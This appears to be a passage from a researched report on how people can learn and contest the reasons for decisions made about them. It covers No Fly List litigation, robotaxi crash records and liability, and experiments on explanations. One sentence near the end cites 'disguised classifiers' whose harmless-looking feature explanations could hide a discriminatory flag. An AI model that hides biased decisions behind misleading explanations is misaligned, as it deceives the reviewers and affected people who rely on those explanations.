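A traveller on the US No Fly List learns at the airport that they can't board, from airline staff who can't explain why. Computers match bookings to the list, but officials decide who goes on it and keep the evidence in a file, so explaining a listing doesn't require methods such as SHAP or LIME. The open questions are how much of the file the government will disclose and whether an innocent person could rebut it.

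The No Fly List is part of the terrorist watchlist, a much larger database of known and suspected terrorists. The watchlist held more than a million names in 2024, according to the federal appeals ruling *Saad Bin Khalid v. Todd Blanche* (Henderson, 2026). The FBI-run Threat Screening Center adds people to the watchlist when there is reasonable suspicion that they are known or suspected terrorists. To put someone on the No Fly List, the Center must also find that they pose one of four kinds of threat, such as a threat of attacking an aircraft. People on the No Fly List can't board flights operated by US airlines or flights that pass through US airspace.

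### Mistaken matches and contested listings

A traveller whom the computer wrongly matches with a listed person can get help without receiving an explanation or learning whose name caused the match. They apply to DHS TRIP, the programme for reviewing travellers' screening problems, and send proof of identity. If officials confirm the mistake, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) puts the traveller on a "Cleared List", according to *Terrorist Watchlist*, an August 2025 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The traveller can also receive a seven-digit number to enter when booking flights.

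Proof of identity doesn't help people who really are on the list but think they shouldn't be. They have to persuade officials that the suspicion is wrong, which is hard if they don't know what they are suspected of.

Most people who apply to DHS TRIP are neither on the watchlist nor mistaken by screeners for someone on it. US citizens, nationals and permanent residents sent it roughly 20,000 requests between December 2021 and September 2023, and GAO found that only 289 of these requests came from people in either group. Many complaints had other causes, such as random searches.

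| Outcome of the request | Number |
|---|---|
| No change to the person's listing | 171 |
| Removed from the watchlist | 88 |
| Mistaken for someone on the watchlist | 21 |
| Moved to a less restrictive part of the watchlist | 9 |

Excluding the 21 mistaken matches, 268 requests came from people who were on the watchlist, and officials removed about a third of these people. Just Security notes that the removals may reflect new information, but may also mean that the list is still full of errors. GAO's figures don't show whether the suspicions about those removed were always false or were reasonable at first, but in either case they should not have been on the list by the time officials checked.

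The 88 people were removed because officials looked at their files again, and explanations seem to have had little to do with it. Only nine people on the No Fly List asked for the reasons during this period. By the end of it, officials had moved one to a less restrictive list and the other eight were still waiting, so none of the 88 removals came from those requests.

### Letters that gave no reasons

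Until 2015, DHS TRIP told people by letter that its review was complete, but did not confirm or deny that they were on the No Fly List.

Thirteen US citizens sued after airlines refused to let them board. The Oregon district court's ruling, *Latif et al v. United States Department of Justice et al* (Brown, 2014), describes how this harmed them. Ayman Latif, a Marine Corps veteran stranded in Egypt, lost disability benefits of $899 a month because he couldn't attend the required evaluations in the United States. Raymond Knaeble, an Army veteran, took 12 days to get home from Colombia, and officials repeatedly detained and searched him on the way.

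American courts decide whether a government procedure is fair by weighing the person's interest, the government's interest, and the risk of error, including how far extra safeguards would reduce that risk. Brown found a high risk of error because reasonable suspicion is a low standard of evidence and the travellers could only guess what to say in their defence. They could appeal to a court, but the judges would see the same one-sided file. Brown quoted an earlier court's warning that if people don't know the charge, "even simple factual errors may go uncorrected".

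Brown also discusses Rahinah Ibrahim, whom the government put on the No Fly List in 2004 because of human error. The government soon took her off it but didn't discover the original mistake until 2013, and she had serious trouble travelling throughout. The mistake was much like the false cash entry in our invented example, but it affected her for nine years.

Brown held that the procedure was unconstitutional. The government had to tell the travellers enough about its reasons for them to submit relevant evidence, but it didn't have to give them classified information.

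### The revised procedure

Since the government changed DHS TRIP in 2015, US citizens and permanent residents whom an airline has turned away can find out whether they are on the No Fly List. If they are, they can ask why, and the Center prepares an unclassified summary of the evidence where possible. The traveller can reply in writing. The Center then either removes the traveller or recommends keeping them on the list, in which case the head of TSA makes the final decision. A traveller who stays on the list can challenge the decision in a federal appeals court.

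This can take years. GAO recommended that the agencies develop overall time frames for watchlist requests, but they had not done so as of its August 2025 report.

Four of the thirteen travellers, including Faisal Kashem, argued that the new procedure was still unfair. They wanted all the reasons, the underlying evidence and a live hearing. In *Kashem v. Barr* (2019), the federal appeals court for the western states ruled against them. It held that the procedure was constitutional in their cases, even though the government had withheld some of its reasons and evidence on national security grounds. A partial explanation can therefore be enough, but the ruling leaves open how much the government can withhold.

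### What could Khalid answer?

Saad Bin Khalid, a US citizen of Pakistani descent, tested this in *Saad Bin Khalid v. Transportation Security Administration*. The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, decided the case on 14 April 2026 in an opinion by Pillard (2026). FBI agents had questioned Khalid in 2012, when he was 16 or 17, about his activities and contacts in Pakistan. In 2019 he couldn't board a flight from Pakistan to the United States.

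The summary he received in January 2022 described him as a threat capable of carrying out a violent act of terrorism. It cited concerns about his "association with a known terrorist organization" and about his candour in the 2012 interview regarding his contacts and activities in Pakistan between 2008 and 2012.

This was far more than Latif got in his letter. Khalid knew which interview and which years the government meant. But he was only 12 or 13 at the start of that period, and the summary didn't identify the organisation or the answers that officials doubted. If they thought he had hidden a friendship with a particular man, for example, knowing the name might have allowed Khalid to show that the two had never met, or that he had mentioned the man to the FBI.

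Instead, his lawyer replied that Khalid had been a minor, had told the truth as far as he could remember, and had no association with foreign terrorists and no wish or ability to attack anyone. An innocent person could hardly say more without knowing the details, but the letter gave officials very little to check, and a guilty person could have written it too.

In June 2022 the head of TSA kept Khalid on the list and told him that the government had withheld other relevant information. He therefore couldn't know whether the two concerns were the main reasons, or whether disproving both would have been enough to get him off the list.

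### Why the court found this adequate

The government withheld parts of the file from Khalid and his lawyers as classified, as sensitive security information or as privileged law enforcement material. The judges read these parts. Khalid guessed that his listing relied on statements by his estranged mother, whom he considered unreliable. The court didn't reveal whether he was right.

The judges followed the same court's 2023 decision that DHS TRIP was adequate. They accepted that a ban on flying affects a significant interest, but held that national security outweighed it because Khalid could travel by other means. That reasoning is not very convincing for someone who lives in Pakistan. He might be able to fly to Canada or Mexico and enter the US by land, but Knaeble's 12-day journey shows how difficult such a trip can be. Brown had called flying the only practical way to make many international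 journeys.

The court described its review of the evidence as "highly deferential". Pillard wrote that nothing in Khalid's reply made it unreasonable for TSA to trust the Center's analysis. That describes the reply fairly, but the reply was weak partly because the summary was vague.

The judges' private reading of the file still gave Khalid some protection. He had argued that the government might have listed him for being a young Muslim man with Pakistani roots. The head of TSA denied this, and the judges confirmed from the sealed material that TSA had relied on relevant and permissible factors in his case. This resembles the arrangement Babic and colleagues favour, in which somebody checks whether a decision is justified and the affected person doesn't need a full explanation. This kind of review should catch a listing with no evidence behind it, but is less likely to catch a false statement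 that looks credible, because Khalid may be the only person who knows what is wrong with it.

### What Tarhuni could answer

Pillard compares Khalid's reply with Tarhuni's, whose case reached a court in Oregon in 2015. Tarhuni had been to Libya in 2011 and 2012, and the government told him it was worried about the "nature and purpose" of these trips. He answered with a detailed description of what he had done there. The government then removed him from the list, based on information that included his answer.

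Tarhuni knew which trips the government meant, so he could explain them. Khalid also received a country and a range of years, but he had to disprove a connection with an unnamed organisation. A full account of his life in Pakistan might have helped, but it couldn't rule out every person who might have belonged to that organisation.

How specific a reason has to be depends on how many things it could refer to. In our invented example, the agency would only need to tell the passenger that it had a concern about the payment, because there was one payment and the passenger could produce the card statement. But "your contacts over four years" could refer to hundreds of people. A person can answer a reason only if it refers to something they can identify and give evidence about, such as a trip, a payment or a meeting.

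Two cases can't show that the wording decided the results. The sealed evidence against Khalid may have been much stronger than the evidence against Tarhuni. Khalid could also have given more detail, and Pillard seems to mention Tarhuni partly to show what a better reply can achieve. But Tarhuni's removal shows that the government can sometimes give a useful reason without disclosing its evidence.

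### The case for secrecy

The government has strong reasons to withhold details. GAO reports that disclosure could reveal how investigators learned about someone, and a terrorist could then change their behaviour, avoid detection and destroy evidence. Suppose three people attended a meeting and one was an informant. If the government tells one of the others that it knows about the meeting, that person has only two people to suspect. An innocent person would need the same detail to explain why they were there, so officials can't disclose such details to help innocent people without also warning terrorists.

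Failing to list a terrorist can also do far more harm than listing someone by mistake. A wrongly listed person can lose a job or years with their family, but a terrorist who boards a plane can kill hundreds of people. Even Brown, who ruled against the government, accepted that no government interest is more compelling than national security.

These arguments justify withholding some reasons more than others. They don't justify much secrecy about whether someone is on the No Fly List, since a person who can't board has probably guessed. The government also has less to protect when the suspect already knows what it knows. Tarhuni knew that he had been to Libya, and the government could have asked him about the trip without exposing anyone who had reported on him there.

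Khalid heard the FBI's questions in his 2012 interview, so repeating them would reveal little. But telling him which answer officials disbelieved could reveal what they had learned since, and from whom. The judges could consider this risk because they had seen the file. Outsiders can't tell whether a more specific summary would have been safe.

### People on the wider watchlist

Most of the secrecy that Brown objected to still applies to people who are on the watchlist but not the No Fly List. The government generally neither confirms nor denies that they are listed. They can fly, but may face long searches and questioning at airports and borders.

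Secrecy about a person's status makes more sense for extra searches. Airports also search people at random, so a suspect can't be sure what an extra search means, and a letter from DHS TRIP disclosing their status would remove that doubt. But an innocent person whom officers search on every trip also can't tell whether they have a false entry to correct or are just unlucky.

The government can sometimes give reasons without revealing a person's watchlist status. According to GAO, when TSA refuses a transport worker a security credential, it may send a summary of the information against them without confirming whether they are on the watchlist. The government could presumably do the same for some travellers. If it wrote to ask a traveller about a trip to Libya, they would have something to answer, though they might also suspect that they were listed.

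Everyone on the No Fly List is also on the wider watchlist, which is the only reason Khalid knew he was on the watchlist. He challenged his watchlist status in a separate case, which the same three judges decided the same day. They held, by two votes to one, that a district court couldn't hear his claim while TSA's order kept him on the No Fly List. Henderson explained that removing him from the watchlist would automatically take him off the No Fly List, and that only an appeals court may set aside TSA's order.

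Pillard dissented, writing that the Center makes the listing decisions and has more evidence than TSA receives, some of which might weaken the case against a traveller. A court that reviews only TSA's order may therefore never see that evidence. The practical effect may be limited, because all three judges thought Khalid could bring a new case against a more recent decision by the Center, which reviews Americans' listings twice a year.

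The ruling doesn't settle whether people who are only on the wider watchlist have a right to know their status or the reasons for it. In 2021 the same court accepted that airport searches can harm someone on one of the less restrictive lists enough for them to sue. Suing can also prompt officials to recheck a file. According to GAO, if the person has also applied to DHS TRIP, the Center gives other agencies ten days to send updates and may then remove the person from the watchlist. That person could get off the list without ever learning what the government had suspected.

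The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, has considered whether the government should tell more listed people their status. Beth Williams, who dissented from that idea, was the board's only remaining member by April 2026, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026), so the board is unlikely to press for it soon.

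## What can passengers of a self-driving car find out after something goes wrong?

The software in a self-driving car classifies other vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights. The passenger isn't suspected of anything, but is on board if the software makes a mistake. Suppose our passenger takes a driverless taxi, or robotaxi, to the airport. The car brakes hard on a clear road, a van hits it from behind, and the passenger breaks a wrist and misses another flight.

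A driving system has to react within roughly 100 milliseconds to avoid collisions, according to *Vision-Language Fusion for Real-Time Autonomous Driving* (Patapati, Srinivasan and Ambati, 2025). Nobody can review a decision made that quickly before it takes effect, or reverse it afterwards. The passenger therefore mainly needs compensation, which usually requires proving that somebody was at fault or that the car was defective.

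A counterfactual explanation is useful to a passenger if it is about the car's actions, such as whether a van would still have hit the car if the car had braked more gently or not at all. The passenger only chose the destination, so they can't use the kind of advice on what to change that might help a refused borrower.

### Explanations during the ride

Tesla and Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, already have displays that communicate with people in the car, according to *What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2024). Researchers are working on systems that also give reasons in words. In a simulation described in *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (Braoui, Bouali and Farhi, 2026), passengers can ask the car to go faster, drive more comfortably or stop. If the car does something else, such as slowing for a pedestrian after a passenger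 asks it to go faster, a language model writes an explanation.

A separate neural network chooses the car's actions. The language model works from the request, the traffic situation and the chosen action, so it can only suggest a plausible reason for that action. The design also calls for clear and reassuring explanations, which suit a nervous passenger better than one who is collecting evidence.

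Engineers can also lay a saliency map over the camera image. If the map highlighted a shadow on the road, that would give an engineer a lead to follow up, but it wouldn't prove to our passenger that the software had mistaken the shadow for an obstacle. Patapati and colleagues cite research in which Grad-CAM, a saliency method, sometimes highlighted road edges that the driving model had never used. In other tests, many saliency maps stayed the same after researchers randomised a model's weights.

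Patapati and colleagues prefer to have the driving model write its own reasons. Their model, XYZ-Drive, takes in a camera image, a map and the next point on the route. One part of its output sets the steering and speed, and another starts a short written explanation. They argue that producing the driving commands and the explanation together eliminates mismatches between them.

Relying on a self-driving car's written reasons to find out what went wrong seems too optimistic, since they can leave out what really drove a decision. The model's training formula rewards it for driving like an expert, driving smoothly and avoiding collisions, but nothing in the formula checks the reasons. A separate collision monitor can also override the model, and the written reasons would then explain something the car didn't do.

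### From a driving log to a sentence

Investigators can also try to work out from a vehicle's recorded movements why it acted as it did. In *Generating Causal Explanations of Vehicular Agent Behavioural Interactions with Learnt Reward Profiles*, Howard, Hawes and Kunze (2025) use a program that turns the recorded track of each of several vehicles into a series of timed actions, such as slowing to a certain speed or changing lanes.

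Next it estimates the priorities behind an action by one of the drivers, human or automated. It simulates other actions the vehicle could have taken and scores each outcome on measures such as speed and distance to the vehicle ahead. Then it finds the weights for these measures that most favour outcomes similar to the real one.

Using these weights, the program calculates the vehicle's best action twice, once in the recorded traffic and once in a simulation where another vehicle acted differently. If the two results differ by more than a set amount, the program labels the other vehicle's action as the cause.

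Suppose a red car overtakes a green one and pulls in 30 metres ahead. The green car can stay at 30 metres per second or slow to 25, which would widen the gap to 50 metres. Howard and colleagues score distance as the gap divided by twice the final speed, up to a maximum of 1. One of their scores for speed is e^(0.05(v − 31.3)), where v is the final speed. For simplicity, suppose both scores have a weight of 1, nothing else counts, and the road ahead is empty if the red car stays behind.

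| | Green keeps its speed | Green slows down | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red overtakes | 0.50 + 0.94 = 1.44 | 1.00 + 0.73 = 1.73 | Slow down |
| Red stays behind | 1.00 + 0.94 = 1.94 | 1.00 + 0.73 = 1.73 | Keep speed |

The overtaking changes which choice is better, so it caused the green car to slow down. The program can then fill in a sentence like Howard and colleagues' example: "Red overtaking caused green to slow down, as green wishes to prioritise safety".

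An investigator can do all this without the manufacturer's help, but the program never runs the car's real software. It treats the vehicle as pursuing some mix of goals and picks weights for them that make the observed action score well. It could therefore attribute braking to those goals when a software fault caused it. The robotaxi company could run a much better test by replaying the recorded sensor data through its own software with the shadow edited out.

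Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2025) also explain a car's behavior from the outside in *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs*. They sorted 830 recorded drives into situations described in plain words, such as driving slowly with a pedestrian nearby, and counted how often each situation led to another. Their program uses these counts to calculate how likely it is that the car will go on to do something desirable, such as stopping for people at a crossing, or something dangerous, such as ignoring a stop sign.

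This could help show whether a car regularly behaves badly in a certain situation, which is closer to what a court needs than a reason for one manoeuvre. But the data did not include the colour of the traffic lights, so Montese and colleagues had to assume every light was red. After a crash at a junction, the dispute might be entirely about the colour of the light.

### What do passengers ask?

Molaei, Robert and Banovic (2025), in *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, studied what people would ask a self-driving car if it could answer. In a laboratory, 17 participants watched six 30-second videos filmed through a windscreen, including two crashes and two near-crashes. The researchers told them the car was driving itself, although a human was driving. After each video they could type questions, and a hidden researcher typed the answers. The participants asked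 more than 300 questions.

| Subject | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring trust after an incident | 23.9% | "Did you record their license number?" |
| What the car can do and how it works | 23.3% | "Can you normally see what the road signs say?" |
| Working out what happened | 18.5% | "Did the rain affect your braking ability?" |
| Contesting a decision | 18.5% | "What made you think it was safe to go over the speed limit?" |
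| Surroundings and condition of the car | 15.5% | "Are your sensors working?" |

Many of these questions are factual, and a good log would be more useful for answering them than a feature attribution. Participants also asked three or four follow-up questions for each main one, which a fixed explanation on a screen doesn't allow for.

In a second experiment, 83 other people watched crashes and near-crashes and then took a quiz about what had happened. One group got no explanation, one could question a language model, one read an account, and one got both.

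| Explanation | Median quiz score |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7 |
| Answers to questions | 58.3 |
| Written account | 65.1 |
| Written account and answers | 65.1 |

Being able to ask questions made little difference on its own. About 95 per cent of the model's answers about the incidents were correct, but only 42 per cent of that group's questions were about the incidents, possibly because people who don't know what happened don't know what to ask.

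The written accounts worked better. Molaei and colleagues adapted them from notes by experts who had studied the videos, and one included a plain statement that the car was at fault. Passengers are unlikely to get similar accounts from a company they might sue.

### When the explanation is wrong

Kaufman and colleagues tested what happens when a car drives well but explains its actions incorrectly. They showed 232 people, with an average age of 24, simulated drives through situations such as roadworks and sudden braking by the car in front. Each person watched nine situations three times, with a different explanation each time. In one version, for example, the car correctly said it was braking for a pedestrian. In another it falsely gave a cyclist as the reason, and in the third it also named the wrong action, such as merging right.

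| Average rating from 0 to 10 | Correct | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Comfort in relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Confidence in the car's driving | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

People rated the driving lower when the explanation was wrong, even though the driving was identical in all three versions. The share who would rather rely on the car than take control fell from 36.5 per cent to 24.3 per cent and then to 16.0 per cent.

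An explanation may colour a passenger's judgment of how the car drove, which matters if they later have to give evidence about it. A smooth explanation might also make bad driving seem better, but Kaufman and colleagues showed participants only good driving. Their participants were also watching the road, so they could see when the explanation called a pedestrian a cyclist, whereas a passenger reading a phone could not.

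### What the car has to record

A record shows what the sensors picked up and what the car did, while an explanation interprets that record. The passenger needs the record to find out whether the road was really clear and to check any explanation the company offers.

In the EU, new cars must have an event data recorder, which saves a few seconds of speed, braking and similar data around a crash. United Nations rules for automated lane keeping, which the EU and many countries outside it apply, require a log of when the system was on and when it alerted the driver to take over. This log helps to establish whether a person or the software was driving, but it doesn't show what the software detected.

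California goes further, requiring self-driving cars to store their sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision and the data to be kept for three years. The rule wouldn't have required any data to be kept if the robotaxi had thrown our passenger forward without a collision. None of these laws requires a company to store a reason for each manoeuvre.

Holding the data also gives the company a good deal of control. After a fatal Tesla crash in California, Fortune (2018) reported that only Tesla could read the data stored in the car, so even federal investigators needed the company's help. Under a 2015 American law, the data in an event recorder belong to the car's owner or lessee, which helps people who crash their own cars but not robotaxi passengers. In Europe, passengers could use their GDPR right of access to request trip details and video of themselves, though a company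 may dispute whether its log of objects on the road counts as their personal data.

### How an injured passenger gets the records

Cowan (2026), in *Get way more money on your Waymo cases*, advises other lawyers who represent injured people to write to the company immediately and tell it to preserve the sensor data, camera video, any investigation reports and the logs of its remote assistance staff. During the case, the lawyer can request these records and question the company's staff under oath. Cowan expects companies to object that some of the material is proprietary. A court can respond by restricting who sees it, and in Cowan's view companies can't use trade secrecy to withhold information central to liability.

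However, our passenger may never reach a court. The Waymo terms that Cowan accepted in March 2026 require injured account holders to take their claims to arbitration, a private process that replaces a trial. It is less clear whether the terms bind a guest riding with the account holder. A cyclist without an account can sue in court, and so may have better access to a public hearing than a Waymo customer.

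Waymo told California regulators in January 2026 that it was providing more than 450,000 driverless trips a week, but public claims by injured robotaxi passengers are hard to find. Arbitration may be one reason, since its results usually stay private. The closest case is a lawsuit that Jenifer Hanki, a cyclist, filed against Waymo and Alphabet in June 2025. Hanki's lawyers, Bay Area Bicycle Law (2025), say a passenger opened the door of a stopped Waymo car into Hanki's path in a San Francisco bike lane.

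### The missing data in *Benavides v. Tesla*

The clearest example of how vehicle data can affect a court case involves bystanders and a car that still needed a driver. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. McGee dropped a phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside the SUV.

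After a crash, Tesla said it could not find the data about it, so the victims' lawyers hired greentheonly, a hacker known for recovering data from damaged Teslas. The hacker opened a copy of the Autopilot computer's contents and found the key data within minutes, marked for deletion. The copy also showed that Tesla had received a snapshot of the collision moments after it happened, according to a Washington Post report quoted by FlowingData (2025).

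In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible. Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Nobody can tell how much the recovered data influenced the verdict, because the jury also heard how Tesla had marketed Autopilot. Judge Beth Bloom did not find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but she ordered it to reimburse costs, The Spokesman-Review reports.

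Tesla has appealed. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the net compensation. That limit would be about $128 million if the court counts only Tesla's share of the compensation. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) also filed a brief supporting Tesla. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which wants the verdict vacated, lists the appeal as pending.

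The victims' lawyers didn't have to rely on Tesla because they had a copy of the data on the car's computer. A robotaxi passenger probably wouldn't have one, since the company would tow away its own car. A court order doesn't always help either. In a separate Florida case about a fatal crash, another judge found in October 2025 that Tesla had shown "deliberate disregard" for two court orders, Electrek reported.

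### Winning without a full explanation

The EU's new Product Liability Directive gives companies a stronger reason to hand over data. It covers products, including software, put on the market after 9 December 2026, so cars already on sale stay under the old rules. An injured person who presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets. The court can also require the company to present the evidence in an easily understandable form, which is the closest the directive comes to a right to an explanation.

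If the company fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. In Florida, Tesla only had to reimburse costs. The court must also presume a defect if:

- the car broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm
- an obvious malfunction caused the injury during ordinary use
- the case is so technically complex that proof would be excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect is likely

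The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions. Braking hard on an empty road sounds like an obvious malfunction, so the passenger might win without learning why the software braked. But the passenger would still have to show that the road was empty, and the best evidence of that is the car's video. The directive covers the broken wrist, but it wouldn't cover a passenger whose only loss was a missed flight.

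Under a 2018 law in Britain, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer has to compensate anyone injured, including passengers. Passengers don't have to prove that the vehicle was defective. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds a licensing scheme, which lets the government require companies to collect and share data and makes it a crime for them to withhold certain safety information. It also creates inspectors who investigate incidents to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame. The government aims to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

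In our example, the British insurer might argue that the van driver was following too closely and caused the crash, so the log could still matter. But once the insurer has paid, it can try to recover the money from the manufacturer, and it has far more money and expertise than a passenger to find out why the car braked.

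## Do explanations help people recognise and contest wrong decisions?

A British insurer can pay experts to find out why a car braked, but most passengers have to judge an explanation on their own. Officials who review a decision may also receive explanations, and must judge whether the computer was right. Researchers have tested explanations on both groups, though mostly with loans, apps and product reviews.

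These experiments measure different outcomes that are easily confused. Suppose our passenger receives a letter attributing the stop to a late purchase and a cash payment. They may understand the letter and feel that the agency treated them fairly. They may also notice that "cash" is wrong and persuade someone to correct it. Only the correction is recourse. Feeling fairly treated could even make a correction less likely, because a satisfied passenger has less reason to check the letter against a card statement.

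Researchers widely agree that explanations should help people contest decisions, but few have spelled out what that means, according to *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026).

### Empty explanations

*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) uses an idea from an older experiment, in which a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library copying machine. When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60 per cent agreed if given no reason, 94 per cent if the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93 per cent if the reason was "because I have to make copies", which adds no information.

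Eiband and colleagues gave 30 people a nutrition app and asked them to plan meals for their mother, who wanted to lose weight but preferred to avoid salad. For lunch the app recommended a salad and offered two alternatives. Ten people got no explanation, ten got real explanations of what the app calculated and how certain it was, and ten got empty explanations, such as a statement that the recommendation would work best "since it was calculated by the algorithm".

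| People out of ten who | No explanation | Empty | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Felt they understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The empty explanations produced almost as much trust as the real ones. The groups were so small that the difference between eight and six people could easily be chance. Choosing the salad also wasn't clearly a mistake, since it might have helped the mother lose weight. Still, an explanation with no content seems to have led some people to set aside what they knew about her.

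Other experiments found that poor explanations made people trust a system less. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, showed people a system that classified images. People underestimated its accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, asked people whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave bogus explanations than when it gave none.

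The results may differ because people could check more in some studies than in others. Anyone can look at a picture and see that an explanation of it makes no sense, and many people have their own opinions about Eurovision songs. Kaufman and colleagues' participants rated a car's wrong explanations poorly when they could see the road for themselves. The people using the nutrition app, however, couldn't check its calculations.

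Passengers know how they paid, so they could reject a false statement about that. But they don't know whether people who buy tickets late with cash smuggle more than others, so a confident sentence about "risk indicators" might satisfy them even if the agency had no evidence for it.

### Do explanations make decisions seem fairer?

Larger experiments suggest that what an explanation says does affect how fair people think a decision is. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, surveyed 4,250 people in Germany, with quotas to match the population's age, gender and education. Each person read about three decisions by public bodies: an asylum seeker's request to move to another city, a daycare application and a university application. Some read that a computer had decided, and others that a human had.

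The decisions came with no reasons, only a statement that they followed the applicable regulations, the general criteria, the causes of the decision in the individual case, or a counterfactual for that case. The last two, which gave individual reasons, made decisions seem fairer than no reasons or more abstract ones did. They increased perceived fairness more for automated decisions than for human ones, and in some cases effectively closed the gap between the two.

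This result is encouraging for a government that wants people to accept automated decisions. It doesn't show whether people can recognise a bad decision, because the participants weren't looking for mistakes. An agency might benefit just as much from giving someone a detailed but wrong account of their case.

Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, tested explanations together with a right to appeal. They asked 267 online participants about Kim, a fictional person whose bank had refused a loan for a house or a holiday. The researchers varied whether the bank explained the refusal, whether a human oversaw the decision, and whether and how Kim could contest it. Participants then separately rated the information Kim received and the procedure.

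Explanations made the information seem much fairer. The effect size (partial eta squared) was 0.22, meaning that explanations accounted for 22 per cent of the variation in ratings not explained by the experiment's other factors. A right to contest made the procedure seem fairer, with an effect size of 0.14. Human oversight had no measurable effect on how fair the procedure seemed, and people rated the process as slightly less consistent and more biased when a human took part.

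A one-point rise in the rating of the procedure went with a 0.87-point rise in overall fairness, compared with 0.27 points for a one-point rise in the rating of the information. An operator that can make only one improvement might therefore please people more by letting them appeal than by explaining its decisions.

Oddly, the right to contest helped just as much when the bank gave no explanation. The data were about 13 times as likely if explanations made no difference to this effect as if they did. People seem to value an appeal even when Kim would have had nothing specific to say in it. Still, participants rated Kim's voice in the process below the midpoint of a scale from −3 to 3, at −1.84 without an appeal and at −0.81 or −0.65 with one, depending on its type. They also thought Kim had little influence over the outcome in every version.

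In their comments, 115 of the 133 people who saw no explanation wanted the bank to give detailed reasons, and 34 wanted it to suggest what Kim could do next. Of the 134 who saw one, 51 still wanted to know more about the process or the algorithm, while 23 worried that more information would be harder to understand.

### What people want from a human reviewer

People generally prefer a human to review an automated decision. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023) suggest in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review* that this is because a human seems easier to influence. In their online study, people who wanted more control over their lives more strongly preferred human review. Participants valued talking to the reviewer both to influence the decision and to make sure the reviewer understood them.

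If our passenger has a wedding invitation to show, they need to be able to influence the officer's decision. But that influence could also favour people who speak the officer's language well or look respectable. A preference for human review therefore isn't evidence that human reviewers make fewer mistakes.

People may also judge reviewers by the wrong things. A study of policy enforcement led by Yurrita (2025) began with 21 interviews, which suggested that people judge decision-makers by their profile, the type of model they use and the source of its data. In a follow-up with 223 people, only the profile affected how able the decision-makers seemed. Yet the source of the data should matter a great deal to a passenger with a false cash entry, however well qualified the officer is.

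In another set of 21 interviews, Yurrita and colleagues asked people who had rented out their homes what they would need to contest a decision made with a public authority's AI. They wanted help understanding the decision, support in contesting it, and clarity about who was responsible. An explanation could partly help them understand the decision, but the rest requires other people, like the free experts and advocates Vredenburgh recommended.

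### Do explanations help reviewers find mistakes?

To help reviewers, an explanation must make them reject more of the computer's wrong results without making them reject more of the right ones. Researchers can measure this more easily than successful appeals because they can choose cases with known answers.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) tested whether explanations help people recognise wrong AI suggestions, using workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, about 100 in each condition. In one task, they read 50 beer reviews and decided whether each was mostly positive or negative. An AI suggested an answer and showed its confidence. Some workers also saw highlights on the words that LIME ranked as most influential. The researchers paid bonuses for accuracy and chose the reviews so that the AI was about as accurate as an average person.

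| Beer reviews | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People alone | 82% |
| AI alone | 84% |
| People shown the AI's answer and confidence | 89% |
| People also shown the highlighted words | 88% |

People working with the AI were more accurate than people or the AI alone, but the explanations did not improve their accuracy on average. Highlighting the reasons for the AI's answer mostly made people agree with it, so they were more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

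A harder task, with questions from a law school admission test, showed the same pattern. Experts had prepared the explanations as short arguments, so poor writing by the AI can't have been the problem, and a good argument is persuasive even when the answer is wrong. The researchers also tried showing the case for the second most likely answer when the AI was unsure. People then followed the uncertain answers less often, but they didn't get significantly more questions right.

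The workers' comments suggest another reason. Of the 138 who mentioned using the explanations, 17 said they used them to check the AI's reasoning and 29 to skim the text faster. An officer with a long queue of flags might well use them to skim too.

*Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl, 2023) similarly found that explanations listing features influenced how fair people thought the AI was, which in turn was related to how readily they followed its recommendations. But the explanations didn't help people tell right recommendations from wrong ones. Slack and colleagues' disguised classifiers make this worrying, because an officer who sees a harmless-looking list of features may become more willing to accept a discriminatory flag.

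### When explanations helped

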